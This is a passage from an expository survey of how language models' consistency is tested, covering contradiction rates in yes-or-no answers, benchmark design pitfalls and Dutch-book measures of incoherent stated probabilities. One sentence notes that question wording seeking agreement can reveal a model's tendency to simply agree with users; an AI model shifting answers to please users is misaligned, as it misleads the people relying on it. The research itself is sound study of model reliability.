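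An access table cannot explain a model that gives a woman's age as 35 in one session and 52 in the next when the prompts are identical. Both answers come from the same row, so the row would have to represent uncertainty about her age, with random sampling picking one of several answers the model considers possible. If repeated sessions gave ages spread over several decades, the model would be best described as having no settled belief about her age.

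## How tests of consistency in yes-or-no answers are built

Measuring how often a language model contradicts itself requires many cases like Ana's and a rule for scoring the answers. Researchers choose a logical relation, write questions linked by that relation, ask them in one session or separate ones, check that the model accepts the premises, and count the conflicting answers. A survey, *Consistency in Language Models* (2025), defines consistency broadly, as using language similarly in similar settings or avoiding contradictions. A test needs a narrower definition, and the choice can change a model's score a good deal.

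### Choosing a relation and writing the questions

The simplest relations are paraphrase, negation, implication and conjunction. The last column of the table shows the result for a model that always answers yes.

| Relation | Questions | Conflicting answers | A model that always says yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | Is Ana on the committee? Is Ana a member of the committee? | yes to one, no to the other | passes |
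| Negation | Is Ana over 40? Is Ana 40 or younger? | the same answer to both | fails |
| Implication | Is Ana on the committee? If she is, is she over 40? Is she over 40? | yes, yes, no | passes |
| Conjunction | Is Ana on the committee? Is Bob? Are they both? | yes, yes, no | passes |

ParaRel, an early paraphrase test that Yanai Elazar and colleagues published in 2021, checked whether a model filled the gap in a factual sentence with the same word after the sentence was rephrased. It treated consistency as separate from accuracy, since a model can give the same wrong word every time. Rewording a question can also push the model toward an answer. In *Evaluating the Effect of Question Wording Variations on Answer Consistency*, Takayama, Ohagi and colleagues add phrases that seek the model's agreement to some of their yes-or-no questions. If the answer changes, the model may simply tend to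 agree with users.

The survey *Empowering LLMs with Logical Reasoning* (2025) gives an example of a failed implication test. Macaw, a question-answering model, answered yes when asked whether a magpie is a bird and whether a bird has wings, but no when asked whether a magpie has wings. This contradiction has the same structure as the one in the Ana case.

Conjunction is harder to test fairly because coherent probabilities can lead to conflicting yes-or-no answers, as in the preface paradox. Suppose a model gives Ana and Bob each a 0.6 probability of being on the committee, treats the two as independent, and says yes to anything more likely than not. It will say yes when asked about each person separately but no when asked whether both are members, because the probability of that is 0.36. This is one reason to test stated probabilities directly.

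Researchers write the questions by hand, fill in templates or convert existing databases. Ghosh et al. (2025), in *Logical Consistency of Large Language Models in Fact-Checking*, started from knowledge graphs, which are databases of linked facts, and found models especially inconsistent on complex queries. Gu and Chen (2026), in *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models*, used templates to write 350 families of five questions. In one family, the original question states that if it is raining, the ground is wet, adds that it is raining, and asks whether the ground is wet. Another version replaces the rule with its logically equivalent contrapositive, "If the ground is not wet, then it is not raining". Others ask whether the ground is not wet, or whether it is not the case that the ground is not wet.

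Mistakes in the questions or the expected answers will look like inconsistency in the model. Gu and Chen checked every family by hand, though they did not measure how well independent reviewers agreed. Salla, Amancherla and Saravanan (2026), in *Quantifying Cross-Query Contradictions in Multi-Query LLM Reasoning*, had three people label each question. They also checked 50 of their 390 cases with a solver, a program that works out whether a set of claims can all be true, and its results matched the labels in all 50.

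### Separate sessions or a single one

Asking each question in a new session tests how a model answers without access to its other answers. *Entailment Closure Failures in Large Language Models* used this design for 3,200 sets of questions and counted a failure when a model affirmed the premises in separate sessions but denied a conclusion that followed from them. Across seven models, the failure rate ranged from 17% to 58%, depending on the logical structure and the number of steps. Two changes to the procedure, one of which repeated the premises in the question about the conclusion, roughly halved the rate for the best models. This fits the idea that some of the contradictions occurred because the models did not have access to the premises.

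In a single session, the model's earlier answers stay in its context. If it has just written that Ana is on the committee, it can use that when someone asks about her age. But if the first answer was wrong, later answers may repeat the mistake to match it, which could make the model more consistent but less accurate. The order of the questions also matters, so a careful tester varies it.

Salla and colleagues ran both versions, but supplied the premises themselves. Each case is a short file of facts and rules, for example about work schedules or access permissions, followed by five to eight questions. For each question, the model must decide whether the file implies a statement, contradicts it or leaves it open. The researchers therefore don't need to find out whether the model believes the premises, but the test reveals little about the model's own beliefs, since the people and rules in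 the file may be invented.

### Checking that the model accepts the premises

When a tester asks about the model's own beliefs, the model contradicts itself by denying a conclusion only if it accepts the premises. For example, a model that says no committee member is 35 can consistently say that Ana is 35 if it also says she is not on the committee.

Suppose a test has 1,000 items, each with two premises and a conclusion, and the model endorses both premises in 400 of them. These are the valid items. The invented results are:

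| Model's answers | Items | Share of all 1,000 | Share of the 400 valid items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endorses both premises, affirms the conclusion | 300 | 30% | 75% |
| Endorses both premises, denies the conclusion | 60 | 6% | 15% |
| Endorses both premises, declines to answer on the conclusion | 40 | 4% | 10% |
| Does not endorse both premises | 600 | 60% | not counted |

The model contradicts itself in 15% of the 400 items where it could have done so, and is incomplete in another 10%. Dividing by all 1,000 items lowers the contradiction rate to 6%, because the total includes 600 items where the model could not have contradicted itself.

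The choice of which items to count can change which of two models looks better. If a second model endorses both premises in 800 items and denies the conclusion in 80 of them, it contradicts itself in 10% of its valid items, compared with 15% for the first. As a share of all items, its rate is 8%, compared with 6% for the first, but it looks worse only because it accepts more premises. Even the comparison on valid items is not quite fair, since the second model's extra valid items may be harder. It would be fairer to compare the two on items whose premises both models accept.

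The test also has to let the model decline to answer. If the model had to answer yes or no, and half of its 40 non-answers became "no", the contradiction rate among valid items would rise from 15% to 20%. The results would also no longer show the incompleteness, even though the model's knowledge had not changed.

A consistency test needs to check whether a model accepts the if-then rule being applied, as well as the fact it is applied to. *Language Models with Rationality* (Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues, 2023) describes the limits of an earlier test, BeliefBank (2021), which used a solver to find and resolve conflicts among a model's yes-or-no answers but relied on rules that people had supplied by hand. If the model rejected one of those rules, its answers could conflict with the rule without conflicting with anything the model accepted.

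In their 2023 system, Kassner and colleagues also asked the model about the rules. They counted a yes to "Is X true?" as a belief in X. They had the model generate reasons for each candidate answer, then asked it whether those reasons were true and whether they implied the answer. They also asked about the negation of each statement, and in one case the model answered yes both to the claim that spiders give live birth and to the claim that they do not. The solver then changed answers to make them more consistent, overriding as little of the model's confidence as possible. This raised consistency by 8 to 11 percentage points without reducing accuracy. Only the combined system improved; the model itself did not change, so it would presumably give the same answers about spiders if asked again.

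Ward, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits*, tested models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral on items from an existing dataset called Leap-of-Thought. A typical item asks whether birds have wings, whether a blackbird is a bird, and whether blackbirds have wings. The first two questions are the premises, and Ward and colleagues left the item out if the model did not say yes to both. Claude Instant 1.2, now an old model, was both the most accurate and the most coherent. Larger models tended to do somewhat better, but with no clear trend, and Mistral 7B scored the same with and without additional training to follow instructions.

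### Models that always say yes or never commit themselves

Ward and colleagues gave a valid item full marks if the model also answered yes to the conclusion, and no marks if it answered no. A program that answered yes to every question would score 100%. It would also affirm that blackbirds have no wings, but this test would not detect that error. A high score therefore shows coherent belief only if there is separate evidence that the model can answer no.

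To catch a model that always says yes, researchers usually include questions whose correct answers differ. In Gu and Chen's question families, whenever the answer to the original question is yes, the answer to its negation is no. A model passes a family only if all five of its answers are correct, so a model that always says yes fails every such family. Researchers can also add unrelated false statements to the list and report how often the model affirms them.

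A model can also avoid contradictions by answering "unknown", which Salla and colleagues treat as making no claim. A model that gave this answer to every question would be perfectly consistent on their main measure, because nothing it said could conflict with the case file. They therefore track how often models answer "unknown". When they added a solver that checked the answers and prompted the model to revise conflicting ones, the share of consistent sets rose from 0.56 to 0.94. "Unknown" made up 17% to 19% of answers both before and after, so the improvement did not come from answering "unknown" more often.

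### Ambiguity and random variation

Answers that seem to contradict each other may be consistent if a question has more than one reading. "Birds have wings", like the earlier claim about mammals and eggs, allows for exceptions, so a model can consistently answer yes to it and no when asked whether a particular injured bird has wings.

Negation can be just as ambiguous. One of Gu and Chen's questions is "Is it NOT the case that it is NOT true that cats are mammals?" The two negations cancel out, so the expected answer is yes. But English speakers often use "Is it not the case that...?" to invite agreement with what follows, which here is "it is not true that cats are mammals". On that reading, the sensible answer is no. GPT-5.4 answered all five questions correctly in only 50% of the families built around nested negation. With a setting that allows more reasoning before it answers, it did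 so in 94%. The extra reasoning may have helped it to work through the negations, or to settle on the literal reading. The capital letters favour the literal reading, but the result would be easier to interpret if the questions asked directly whether a sentence is true or false.

Random sampling can produce apparent inconsistency even when the wording stays the same. If a model says yes to a question in 90% of sessions and no in the rest, two sessions with identical wording will disagree 18% of the time (2 × 0.9 × 0.1). An 18% disagreement rate in a paraphrase test would therefore show no effect of paraphrasing. A tester should repeat the original question and compare its disagreement rate with the rate for the reworded versions. Sampling affects the premise check too. If the model independently endorses each of two premises in 90% of sessions, an item that passes the check once has only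 an 81% chance of passing it again.

Many researchers instead set the temperature, which controls the randomness of sampling, to zero. The model then picks its most probable next word each time, so its answers hardly vary between identical prompts. Ward and colleagues did this and treated their models as deterministic, though they noted that this is not strictly true. Some models, including OpenAI's o4-mini, do not offer the setting.

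Setting the temperature to zero can also hide the lack of a settled belief. If "yes" has a probability of 0.51 and "no" has 0.49, the model will answer yes every time until a small change in wording makes "no" more probable. The tester would then record a contradiction between two paraphrases, although each answer was only slightly more probable than the alternative.

The number of items limits how precise a result can be. In the invented test, 60 contradictions among 400 valid items give a 95% margin of error of about 3.5 percentage points. Gu and Chen report that GPT-5.4 was consistent in 86.6% of families and Claude Sonnet 4 in 86.9%. With 350 families, that difference is too small to show that one model is more consistent than the other.

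### Separating contradiction from plain error

A model that makes occasional mistakes will also contradict itself occasionally. If a benchmark counts a set of questions as consistent only when every answer is correct, a few scattered mistakes can make the model look much less coherent than it is. For example, a model that answers each question correctly 98% of the time will get all five questions in a set right about 90% of the time (0.98⁵), if its mistakes are independent.

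*Logical Consistency Under Pressure* tested eighteen models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, on 493 sets of logically related questions. GPT-4.1 did best, answering 83.0% of individual questions correctly but giving consistent answers on only 46.7% of the sets. Ordinary mistakes could explain almost all of this gap, without any special weakness in relating one answer to another. The test has 1,904 questions, or about 3.9 per set. If a set counts as consistent only when every answer is right, and errors are spread at random, we would expect a model with 83.0% accuracy to be consistent on about 0.83³·⁹, or 48%, of the sets.

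Scoring against supplied premises causes a similar problem. Salla and colleagues count a set of answers as inconsistent if the answers and the case file cannot all be true. Suppose the file states that Ana is on the committee and that all its members are over 40. If the model answers that the file contradicts "Ana is over 40", that one mistake makes the whole set inconsistent, even if the model's answers agree with each other. But if the file doesn't give Bob's age and the model wrongly answers that it implies he is over 40, the solver finds no conflict, because Bob could be over 40 without contradicting the file or the other answers.

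Gu and Chen's main result is that GPT-5.4-mini answered 98.9% of the original questions correctly, but got all five versions right in only 60.3% of families. It got both the original and the changed question right in 98.7% of families for the passive voice, 84.6% for double negation and 72.4% for contrapositives. These differences are too large for chance, so random slips are an unlikely explanation. Still, each question supplied its own rule about the rain, and working backwards from "if the ground is not wet, then it is not raining" is harder than applying the original rule. The model may have failed at that inference without having conflicting beliefs about whether the ground was wet.

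More reasoning raised GPT-5.4-mini's overall consistency to 85.4%, while o4-mini, which OpenAI designed for reasoning, reached 96.9%. GPT-5.4's overall consistency was 86.6% with or without the extra reasoning. The extra reasoning made it much more consistent on nested negation, but its consistency fell from 92% to 20% on questions with words like "every" and "some".

That collapse looks less incoherent once we separate the wrong answers by type. With more reasoning, GPT-5.4 answered 131 of the 250 questions of this sort correctly and replied "Cannot be determined" to the other 119, so it never said yes where the answer was no, or the reverse. These families failed because the model did not draw conclusions that followed from the premises, which makes its answers incomplete. "Cannot be determined" is a stronger reply than "I don't know", since it wrongly implies that the premises leave the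 question open, but it does not commit the model to a contradiction about the people or things in the question. A benchmark that reports only one consistency score would not distinguish this from a model that affirms and denies the same claim.

Gu and Chen ran these tests in April 2026, and developers have released stronger models since. Asking models to think step by step raised GPT-5.4-mini's score by only 1.4 points and didn't raise GPT-5.4's at all. So in this test, the developer's setting for the amount of reasoning affected scores much more than an instruction in the prompt did.

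### Judging statements without believing them

Another way to test consistency is to ask a model about logic directly. In *LogiConBench*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) generate problems with a program that builds a network of statements with links such as "implies" and "contradicts", selects two to five statements, and works out which combinations of true and false are possible. The program then turns the statements into English with templates and randomly chosen words. The team released 280,000 problems and tested 14 models.

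According to its review version, *LogiConBench* (2026) was designed to pose harder problems because the strongest models, such as GPT-5 and Grok 4 Fast, already scored above 95% on earlier consistency benchmarks, including BeliefBank. The new benchmark has three tasks.

- Judging: the model sees several statements, each labelled true or false, and has to say whether the labels lead to a contradiction. The best models were right in roughly 85% to 95% of cases.
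- Listing: the model has to give every consistent way of labelling the statements. GPT-5 was the best, with complete and correct lists for 34% of problems on average, even with three worked examples that included the reasoning.
- Generating: starting from premises that are consistent with each other, the model has to write new statements that also fit together. The best models managed this for about 84% of combinations of two statements and 43% of combinations of five.

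For example, the three statements m, m → o and o have eight possible labellings, and the table of four worlds at the start shows that four of them are consistent. In the listing task, a model has to find all four and no others. The exact score gives no credit if the model misses even one, so 34% looks worse than it is. On problems with three statements, GPT-5's lists were exactly right 50.5% of the time, but it scored 0.81 out of 1 on a measure that gives partial credit. With five statements, which have 32 labellings, its exact score fell to 15.5%.

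Some low scores have little to do with logic. Grok 4 Fast often failed to produce a list in the required format. Claude 3.5 Haiku almost always judged the labels consistent. On five-statement problems without worked examples, it correctly judged 95.1% of the consistent labellings but only 2.4% of the inconsistent ones, for an average of about 49%, which is close to chance. In the generating task, a combination counts as consistent only if every statement in it is true according to labels the testers fixed beforehand. A model could therefore write five statements that are consistent with each other and still fail because one of them had the wrong label.

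None of these tasks measures whether the model's own beliefs are consistent. The statements contain random words, so the model probably has no opinion about them. It could list all four labellings of m, m → o and o correctly, and then say in separate sessions that Ana is on the committee, that its members are over 40 and that she is 35. Conversely, someone with perfectly consistent beliefs about Ana might be unable to list the labellings of five abstract statements. The benchmark measures an ability that would help a model notice conflicts, so a low score may explain why it overlooks some of them, but does not show that its beliefs conflict.

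### Questions on which every answer is right

A test can measure consistency separately from accuracy by using problems with several correct answers. In *Self-Consistency of Large Language Models under Ambiguity*, Bartsch, Jorgensen and colleagues used sequences of whole numbers that can continue in more than one way. For example, 1, 2, 4 might continue with 8 if each number doubles, or with 7 if the gap grows by one each time. Both are correct, but a model that chooses 8 in one context should not use the gap rule in another. OpenAI's models were consistent in 67% to 82% of cases on average, far more often than if they had answered at random, and more capable models were more consistent.

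Tsujimura, Rikters and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Belief Consistency of Large Language Models*, apply the same idea to reasoning. People often read the text a model writes while solving a problem as a record of how it reached its answer, which makes sense only if the model's beliefs change in step with the text. To test this, Tsujimura and colleagues compare those beliefs before and after the text grows longer, using multiple-choice questions on which any option is correct. Suppose Ana, Bob and Carla are all on a committee and someone asks the model to pick a member. Any choice is correct, but if the model picks Ana and its later text depends on having picked Bob, the text is inconsistent with its choice. The design also lets researchers separate failures of reasoning from biases, such as a preference for a certain option.

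Size alone did not make models more consistent. Further pre-training on code and mathematical text did make them more consistent in this sense, but the same models also made more logical failures, which Tsujimura and colleagues describe as a seeming contradiction. They conclude that consistent beliefs and surface consistency need not go together. If so, a test that checks only for conflicts between finished answers could rank models differently from one that tracks their beliefs as the text develops. The result on size does not necessarily conflict with what Bartsch and colleagues found, because the more capable models in that study may have differed in training as well as size.

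### Testing whether an answer is stable

Before looking for a contradiction between two answers, a tester needs some reason to think that the model would give those answers again. Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026), in *Is This Your Final Answer?*, propose a measure of stability that they call cross-contextual consistency. They add a sentence on the same topic that has no bearing on the answer. For instance, before asking which EP the singer Rosalía released in 2019, they write that an artist might release an EP in any year of their career. They collect 30 answers to the original question and 30 to versions with various added sentences. The score is

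C3 = 1 − D(P, P′),

where P is the distribution of answers to the original question, P′ is the distribution with the added sentences, and D is a distance between the two, scaled to run from 0 to 1. If the irrelevant sentences make no difference, the score is 1.

Wu and colleagues tested 16 models on six benchmarks and ten more models on one of them, a set of school statistics questions. On those questions, newer models tended to be more stable, and stable answers were more likely to be correct, even though the stability score is calculated without the correct answers. How well the score predicted accuracy varied by subject. For arithmetic word problems, a correct answer scored higher than an incorrect one in about 92% of random pairs. A simpler measure, how often a model repeats its answer to an unchanged question, did so in 86%. On the statistics questions, the two figures were 60% and 58%,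 little better than the 50% expected from guessing.

The measure does not test logical relations between answers. In every context, a model could answer that Ana is on the committee, that all members are over 40, and that she is 35. These answers would be perfectly stable but would contradict each other. Because the score compares two distributions, it can also be high for a model that has no settled belief. If the model gave Ana's age as 35 in half its answers and 52 in the other half, with or without the added sentences, the distributions would match and the score would be close to 1. Checking how often the model repeats its answer would reveal the instability. A tester could use both measures to remove unstable answers, then look for contradictions among the rest.

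## How tests of coherence in stated probabilities are built

A model's yes-or-no answers can conflict even when its credences are coherent, as the preface paradox shows. Researchers can avoid this problem by asking for probabilities instead. They choose claims with known logical links, ask how probable each one is, and check the answers against the laws of probability. Most use the number the model writes, though some calculate a credence from how likely the model is to agree with the claim.

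A single law of probability is easy to check, such as the law that the probabilities of a claim and its negation add up to 1. But answers can obey every law a tester thought to check and still break another. A theorem that the mathematician Bruno de Finetti published in 1937 provides a test that covers all the laws at once.

### Bets that make a profit whatever happens

Suppose a bettor can buy and sell bets at the model's stated probabilities. If the model gives a claim a probability of 0.3, the bettor can pay 0.3 for a bet that returns 1 if the claim is true, or sell that bet for 0.3 and pay out 1 if the claim is true. A Dutch book is a set of such bets that gives the bettor a profit, and the model a loss, in every possible world. Stated probabilities are coherent if someone could spread a total probability of 1 over the possible worlds so that each claim gets its stated probability. De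 Finetti proved that, for any finite list of claims, the stated probabilities are coherent if and only if no Dutch book exists.

Suppose a language model has a credence of 0.9 in m ("Ana is on the committee"), 0.9 in m → o ("if she is, she is over 40") and 0.3 in o ("she is over 40"). The first two claims each have a 0.1 probability of being false, so the probability that both are true is at least 0.8. If both are true, o is true, so the model's credence in o should also be at least 0.8.

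The bettor exploits the gap by selling bets on m and m → o for 0.9 each and buying a bet on o for 0.3, which leaves 1.5 in hand. The table shows the outcome in each of the four worlds.

| World | In hand | Pays out on m and m → o | Collects on o | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: on the committee, over 40 | 1.5 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2: on the committee, not over 40 | 1.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 3: not on the committee, over 40 | 1.5 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 |
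| 4: not on the committee, not over 40 | 1.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

The bettor makes at least 0.5. Doubling every bet would double the profit, so a measure of incoherence has to limit the stakes. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, use the largest profit that a bettor can guarantee per unit staked:

profit(p) = max over b of min over w of Σ bᵢ(wᵢ − pᵢ), where Σ|bᵢ| ≤ 1.

Here pᵢ is the stated probability of claim i, wᵢ is 1 if the claim is true in world w and 0 if it is false, and bᵢ is the stake, which is negative when the bettor sells. Ana's case has three unit stakes, so the guaranteed profit per unit staked is 0.5/3, or one sixth.

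This number is also the distance to the nearest coherent forecast, if we measure distance by the largest change to any one credence. Lowering the first two credences by one sixth and raising the third by one sixth gives about 0.733, 0.733 and 0.467, which are coherent. No smaller change would be enough, because moving a price changes the profit on a unit bet by at most the same amount, so removing a profit of 0.5 on three unit bets requires moving at least one price by at least a sixth. For the same reason, no other set of bets could guarantee more than a sixth per unit. Andrews and Sarkar use the minimax theorem from game theory to prove that the largest guaranteed profit per unit always equals this distance.

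A guaranteed profit of 0.02 means that someone could make the answers coherent by changing each one by at most 2 percentage points. The tester doesn't need to know which claims are true, so the measure also works for events that haven't happened yet. But it doesn't measure accuracy, since a forecaster who is certain that every share price will rise by exactly 150% tomorrow is perfectly coherent.

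### Ignorance and conditionals

Asking for a single number makes it hard for a model to express uncertainty about which number to give. If the model in the example had not connected m with m → o, it might give o a credence of 0.5 because it had no estimate of Ana's age. The same bets would then guarantee 0.3, or 0.1 per unit. The measure would therefore treat failing to draw the conclusion as a milder form of the same fault as contradicting it by holding that Ana is probably under 40.

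*Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) proposes letting models answer with intervals, an idea the statistician Peter Walley developed in 1991. A bettor would have to buy bets at the top of each interval and sell them at the bottom, and could guarantee a profit only if no coherent set of credences fitted inside the intervals. For example, credences of 0.9 in m and m → o imply that o has a probability between 0.8 and 0.9. If a model with those credences answered that the probability of o was between 0.3 and 1, it would be safe from a guaranteed loss, because that interval includes coherent values such as 0.8. The answer would still be incomplete, because the interval is wider than the one its credences imply. None of the experiments below uses intervals, so they cannot distinguish incoherent answers from incomplete ones in this way.

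Conditionals cause a different difficulty. If someone asks how likely Ana is to be over 40 if she is on the committee, the natural answer is the probability that she is over 40 (o) given that she is on the committee (m). This can be much lower than the probability of the material conditional m → o, which is true whenever she is not on the committee. Suppose a model thinks that Ana has a 0.1 chance of being on the committee and that half its members are over 40. It answers 0.5. A tester who treated 0.5 as the model's price for a bet on m → o could buy that bet for 0.5 and a bet on m for 0.1. At least one of the bets always pays 1, so the tester would record a guaranteed profit of at least 0.4, although the model had only read the question in the usual way.

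### Fourteen questions about a share price

Andrews and Sarkar avoided conditionals by asking about share prices. They picked two stocks on each of 50 trading days between August and December 2025 and tested 15 models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. In each prompt, they listed a stock's returns over the previous 60 trading days, divided by their standard deviation, and asked how likely the next day's return was to fall in a certain range.

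The four basic ranges for the return were below −1, from −1 to 0, from 0 to 1, and 1 or above. They combine into 14 events that are neither impossible nor certain, such as a return between −1 and 1. Andrews and Sarkar asked about each event in a separate session, to imitate questions from users who have no shared context, and told the model to give four decimal places. In one especially incoherent set of answers, the model assigned a probability of 0.4000 to the range from −1 to 0, 0.3833 to the range from 0 to 1, and 0.8167 to the two together, instead of 0.7833. The gap of 0.0334, spread over three bets, guarantees a profit of about 0.011 per unit.

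The mean profit ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. Changes of about 0.2 percentage points would usually have made GPT-OSS-120B's answers coherent, while Mistral Small's typically needed a change of about 20 points in at least one answer. Rounding can't explain even GPT-OSS-120B's incoherence, because it can produce a profit of at most 0.00005, and the profit for that model was at least 0.001 on 48 of the 100 stock-days and at least 0.01 on six.

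Accuracy varied much less. The models' Brier scores, averaged over events, were all between 0.197 and 0.216, perhaps because daily share prices are hard to predict. More coherent models tended to be more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.91.

### Linked events and irrelevant remarks

The measured incoherence depends on which events a tester asks about. Adding an event can never lower the bettor's profit, because the bettor can ignore it. Andrews and Sarkar found that the profit rose when they added questions about two stocks moving together, but the extra questions alone might have explained the increase. So they ran a second comparison that always used eight events, four about one stock and four about both. In the linked sets, the four joint events together made up one of the single-stock events, so their probabilities had to add up to that event's probability. In the dispersed sets,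 the joint events belonged to different single-stock events. The profit was 0.00097 higher for the linked sets than for the dispersed sets, and 0.0021 higher in a similar comparison of returns on two different days. These differences are small, but GPT-OSS-120B's average profit in the basic test was only 0.002.

Andrews and Sarkar also used GPT-OSS-120B to see how the procedure affects coherence on the original 14 events:

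| Change to the procedure | Effect on guaranteed profit |
|---|---|
| Listing how often past returns fell in each range | lower |
| Telling the model to count these itself and start from the proportions | much higher |
| Naming the company | slightly higher |
| Naming the company and adding a news headline about it | much higher |
| Asking about an event and its opposite together | lower |
| Asking about two less closely related events together | higher |
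| Asking about all 14 events together | close to zero |
| Averaging the answers from five passes | slightly lower |

Averaging made little difference because 95% of the answers were identical in all five passes, so random sampling was not the main cause of the incoherence. When the model was asked about all 14 events together, its answers were about as incoherent as rounding would make them, which suggests that it could apply the laws of probability when the related questions were in its context.

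Irrelevant remarks made the model less coherent, in some cases by a factor of about ten. Andrews and Sarkar added one of seven notes from the person asking, such as "I had coffee this morning, by the way" or a remark that their phone battery was at 70%. Most of the notes raised the profit significantly. Of the two with the largest effects, one expressed optimism about the stock and the other a gut feeling that "the probability is around 70%".

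The gut-feeling note gives the model different evidence in different sessions, so it is not a clean test of coherence. The note supports a probability of 0.7 that the return will be below 0 when that is the question, but 0.7 that it will be 0 or above when that is the question instead. A model could reasonably give the user's opinion some weight in each session and still give incoherent answers. This reasoning doesn't apply to the coffee, which is no evidence about the stock.

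Andrews and Sarkar point out that they tested only one kind of forecast and studied the effects of procedure in only one model, which they chose partly because it seemed unusually coherent. The ranking of the 15 models might change under another procedure. They also warn that the measure applies to a model's responses, which may not correspond to true beliefs in any meaningful sense.

### Other checks on forecasts

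Earlier tests checked selected laws of probability instead of searching for the best possible set of bets. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) applied ten checks to questions from prediction markets and news stories. They also measured guaranteed profit, but used a betting rule that penalises errors near 0 and 1 more heavily. A model that gives an event a probability of 0.5 and its opposite 0.6 scores about 0.010, while one that gives 0.89 and 0.01 scores about 0.057. Each pair's sum differs from 1 by 0.1, and both pairs score 0.05 on Andrews and Sarkar's measure.

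Paleka and colleagues counted any score of 0.01 or more as a violation. On the market questions, o1-mini, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, violated the negation check in 58% of pairs and the check that an event is no more likely than its consequences in 27%. Violations of the rule for conditional probabilities predicted a model's accuracy well, correlating at 0.92 with Brier scores on the market questions. Negation violations were less reliable predictors, with correlations of 0.60 on the market questions and −0.36 on the news questions.

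They also tried to repair incoherent forecasts. For each question, their program asked GPT-4o-mini related questions and adjusted the answers to satisfy a law of probability. This made the forecasts more consistent with that law, but did not reliably improve accuracy or consistency with other laws. A good score on one check is therefore weak evidence of coherent credences. For example, a model that always answered 50% would pass the negation and paraphrase checks.

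Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, compared separate chats with a single dialogue in October 2026. They tested three properties, with ten scenarios for each:

- Extensionality: two descriptions of the same event get the same probability.
- Monotonicity: a more demanding event gets no higher a probability than a less demanding one.
- Normalisation: an event and its opposite get probabilities that add up to 1.

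In separate chats, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a 60% chance that Russia would control at least 70% of the Donbas at the end of October 2026, and an 80% chance that it would control at least 75%. The three models tested violated most of the properties in more than half of the scenarios. In a single dialogue, Gemini's overall violation rate fell to 10%, and Gemma 4 31B had only one violation in 30 scenarios.

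The rates for separate chats are probably too high as a measure of incoherence. Filbry and colleagues counted any deviation as a failure and sampled with some randomness, so a model whose answers moved by one percentage point would often fail. Some of the paired questions also don't match exactly. In one pair, the questions are whether Elon Musk will be removed as Tesla's chief executive before 2027 and whether he will still hold the job on 1 January 2027. He could also resign, so the two probabilities may reasonably add to less than 1.

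Asking the same questions several times shows how much of a violation is noise. Li, He and Li (2026) did this in *Beyond Calibration* with Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities instead of text. In each of 480 pairs, one question asked whether a label applied to a passage and the other asked whether it did not. The two probabilities should sum to 1, but the total was off by 0.064 on average, about five times as much as random variation between repeats would explain.

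Li and colleagues also found that a model's coherence score depends on how the tester obtains its probabilities. On the same 480 pairs, Qwen3.8-27B missed by 0.293 when they used the probabilities of "yes" and "no" as the first token of its reply, but by 0.122 when they asked it to write down a probability. With the first method, the model rejected both a statement and its negation in 196 pairs.

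### Standards for people who have not done the sums

De Finetti's standard requires logical omniscience. The calculation includes only logically possible worlds, so every logical truth must get a probability of 1, even if nobody has proved it. In *Slightly more realistic personal probability* (1967, online edition 2012), the philosopher Ian Hacking objected that a person who followed the theory fully would have to compute a remote digit of π before betting on it, even if the computation cost more than the prize.

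Hacking's remedy was to replace what is logically possible with what is possible as far as the person knows. In Ana's case, someone who has never combined m with m → o has not ruled out the impossible world 5, in which both are true and Ana is not over 40. If world 5 is included, credences of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3 are coherent. For example, the person could give 0.3 to world 1, 0.5 to world 5, and 0.1 each to worlds 2 and 4. The bettor would lose 0.5 on the bets in the table if world 5 were actual, so this person does not see those bets as a sure win. Once the person sees that world 5 is impossible, they have to move its 0.5 elsewhere and change at least one of their credences.

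Halpern and Pucella argue that equivalent claims must have the same probability when probabilities describe objective facts about the world, but not when they describe someone's opinions, because that person may not notice that the claims are equivalent.

Hacking's standard seems fair to a limited reasoner, but it is hard to use as a test. A tester could excuse any incoherent answer by supposing that the model had not ruled out some impossible world, so the tester would need separate evidence of what the model had worked out. The standard also doesn't settle what credence a reasoner should give a claim it hasn't worked out, such as that a remote digit of π is a 7.

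*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) addresses this second problem with an imaginary stock market. Each mathematical sentence has a share worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. Every day the reasoner sets a price for each share, which serves as its credence in the sentence, while a slow process of deduction proves new theorems. The reasoner is a logical inductor if no trader can make unlimited profits over time while risking only a limited amount. This test includes only traders whose strategies an algorithm can produce in polynomial time.

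Garrabrant and colleagues describe an algorithm that meets this criterion and prove that its credences become coherent in the limit. The algorithm also learns patterns long before it can prove the individual cases. If no quick method predicts remote digits of π, it eventually assigns each one about a 10% chance of being a 7. It can also learn that two claims about a program's output cannot both be true before running the program.

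A logical inductor could have the incoherent credences about Ana on one day. But if it kept making the same mistake about one committee member after another, a trader could repeat the same three bets and profit without limit. The criterion therefore allows isolated mistakes but rules out a lasting, easily found pattern of incoherence, so no finite list of a language model's answers could show that the model failed it. Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm impractical because it uses resources inefficiently and may take an extremely long time to become coherent.

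### Limiting how many claims a bettor can combine

Dragonevskiy's September 2026 preprint offers a standard that a tester can apply to a finite set of answers. It limits each set of bets to at most k claims, which must be linked by a rule of inference, instead of limiting the bettor's computing time. A model meets the standard to degree (k, ε) if no bettor under these limits can guarantee a profit of more than ε per unit staked.

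The credences about Ana pass with k = 2, because any two of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3 are coherent on their own. With k = 3, the bettor can bet on all three claims and guarantee a profit of one sixth per unit. For a fixed k, a computer can check all the permitted sets of bets in polynomial time, but checking full coherence is as hard as the satisfiability problem.

Dragonevskiy calls this a measure of how well a model understands the words in the claims. That description seems too generous, since a model that gave every claim a probability of 0.5 would pass many of the checks without having learned anything. The preprint acknowledges this and adds that a coherent believer in a flat earth would pass too. The standard is more convincing as a graded version of coherence, which measures how many claims someone has to combine before a model's credences conflict.

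### Authors who disagree

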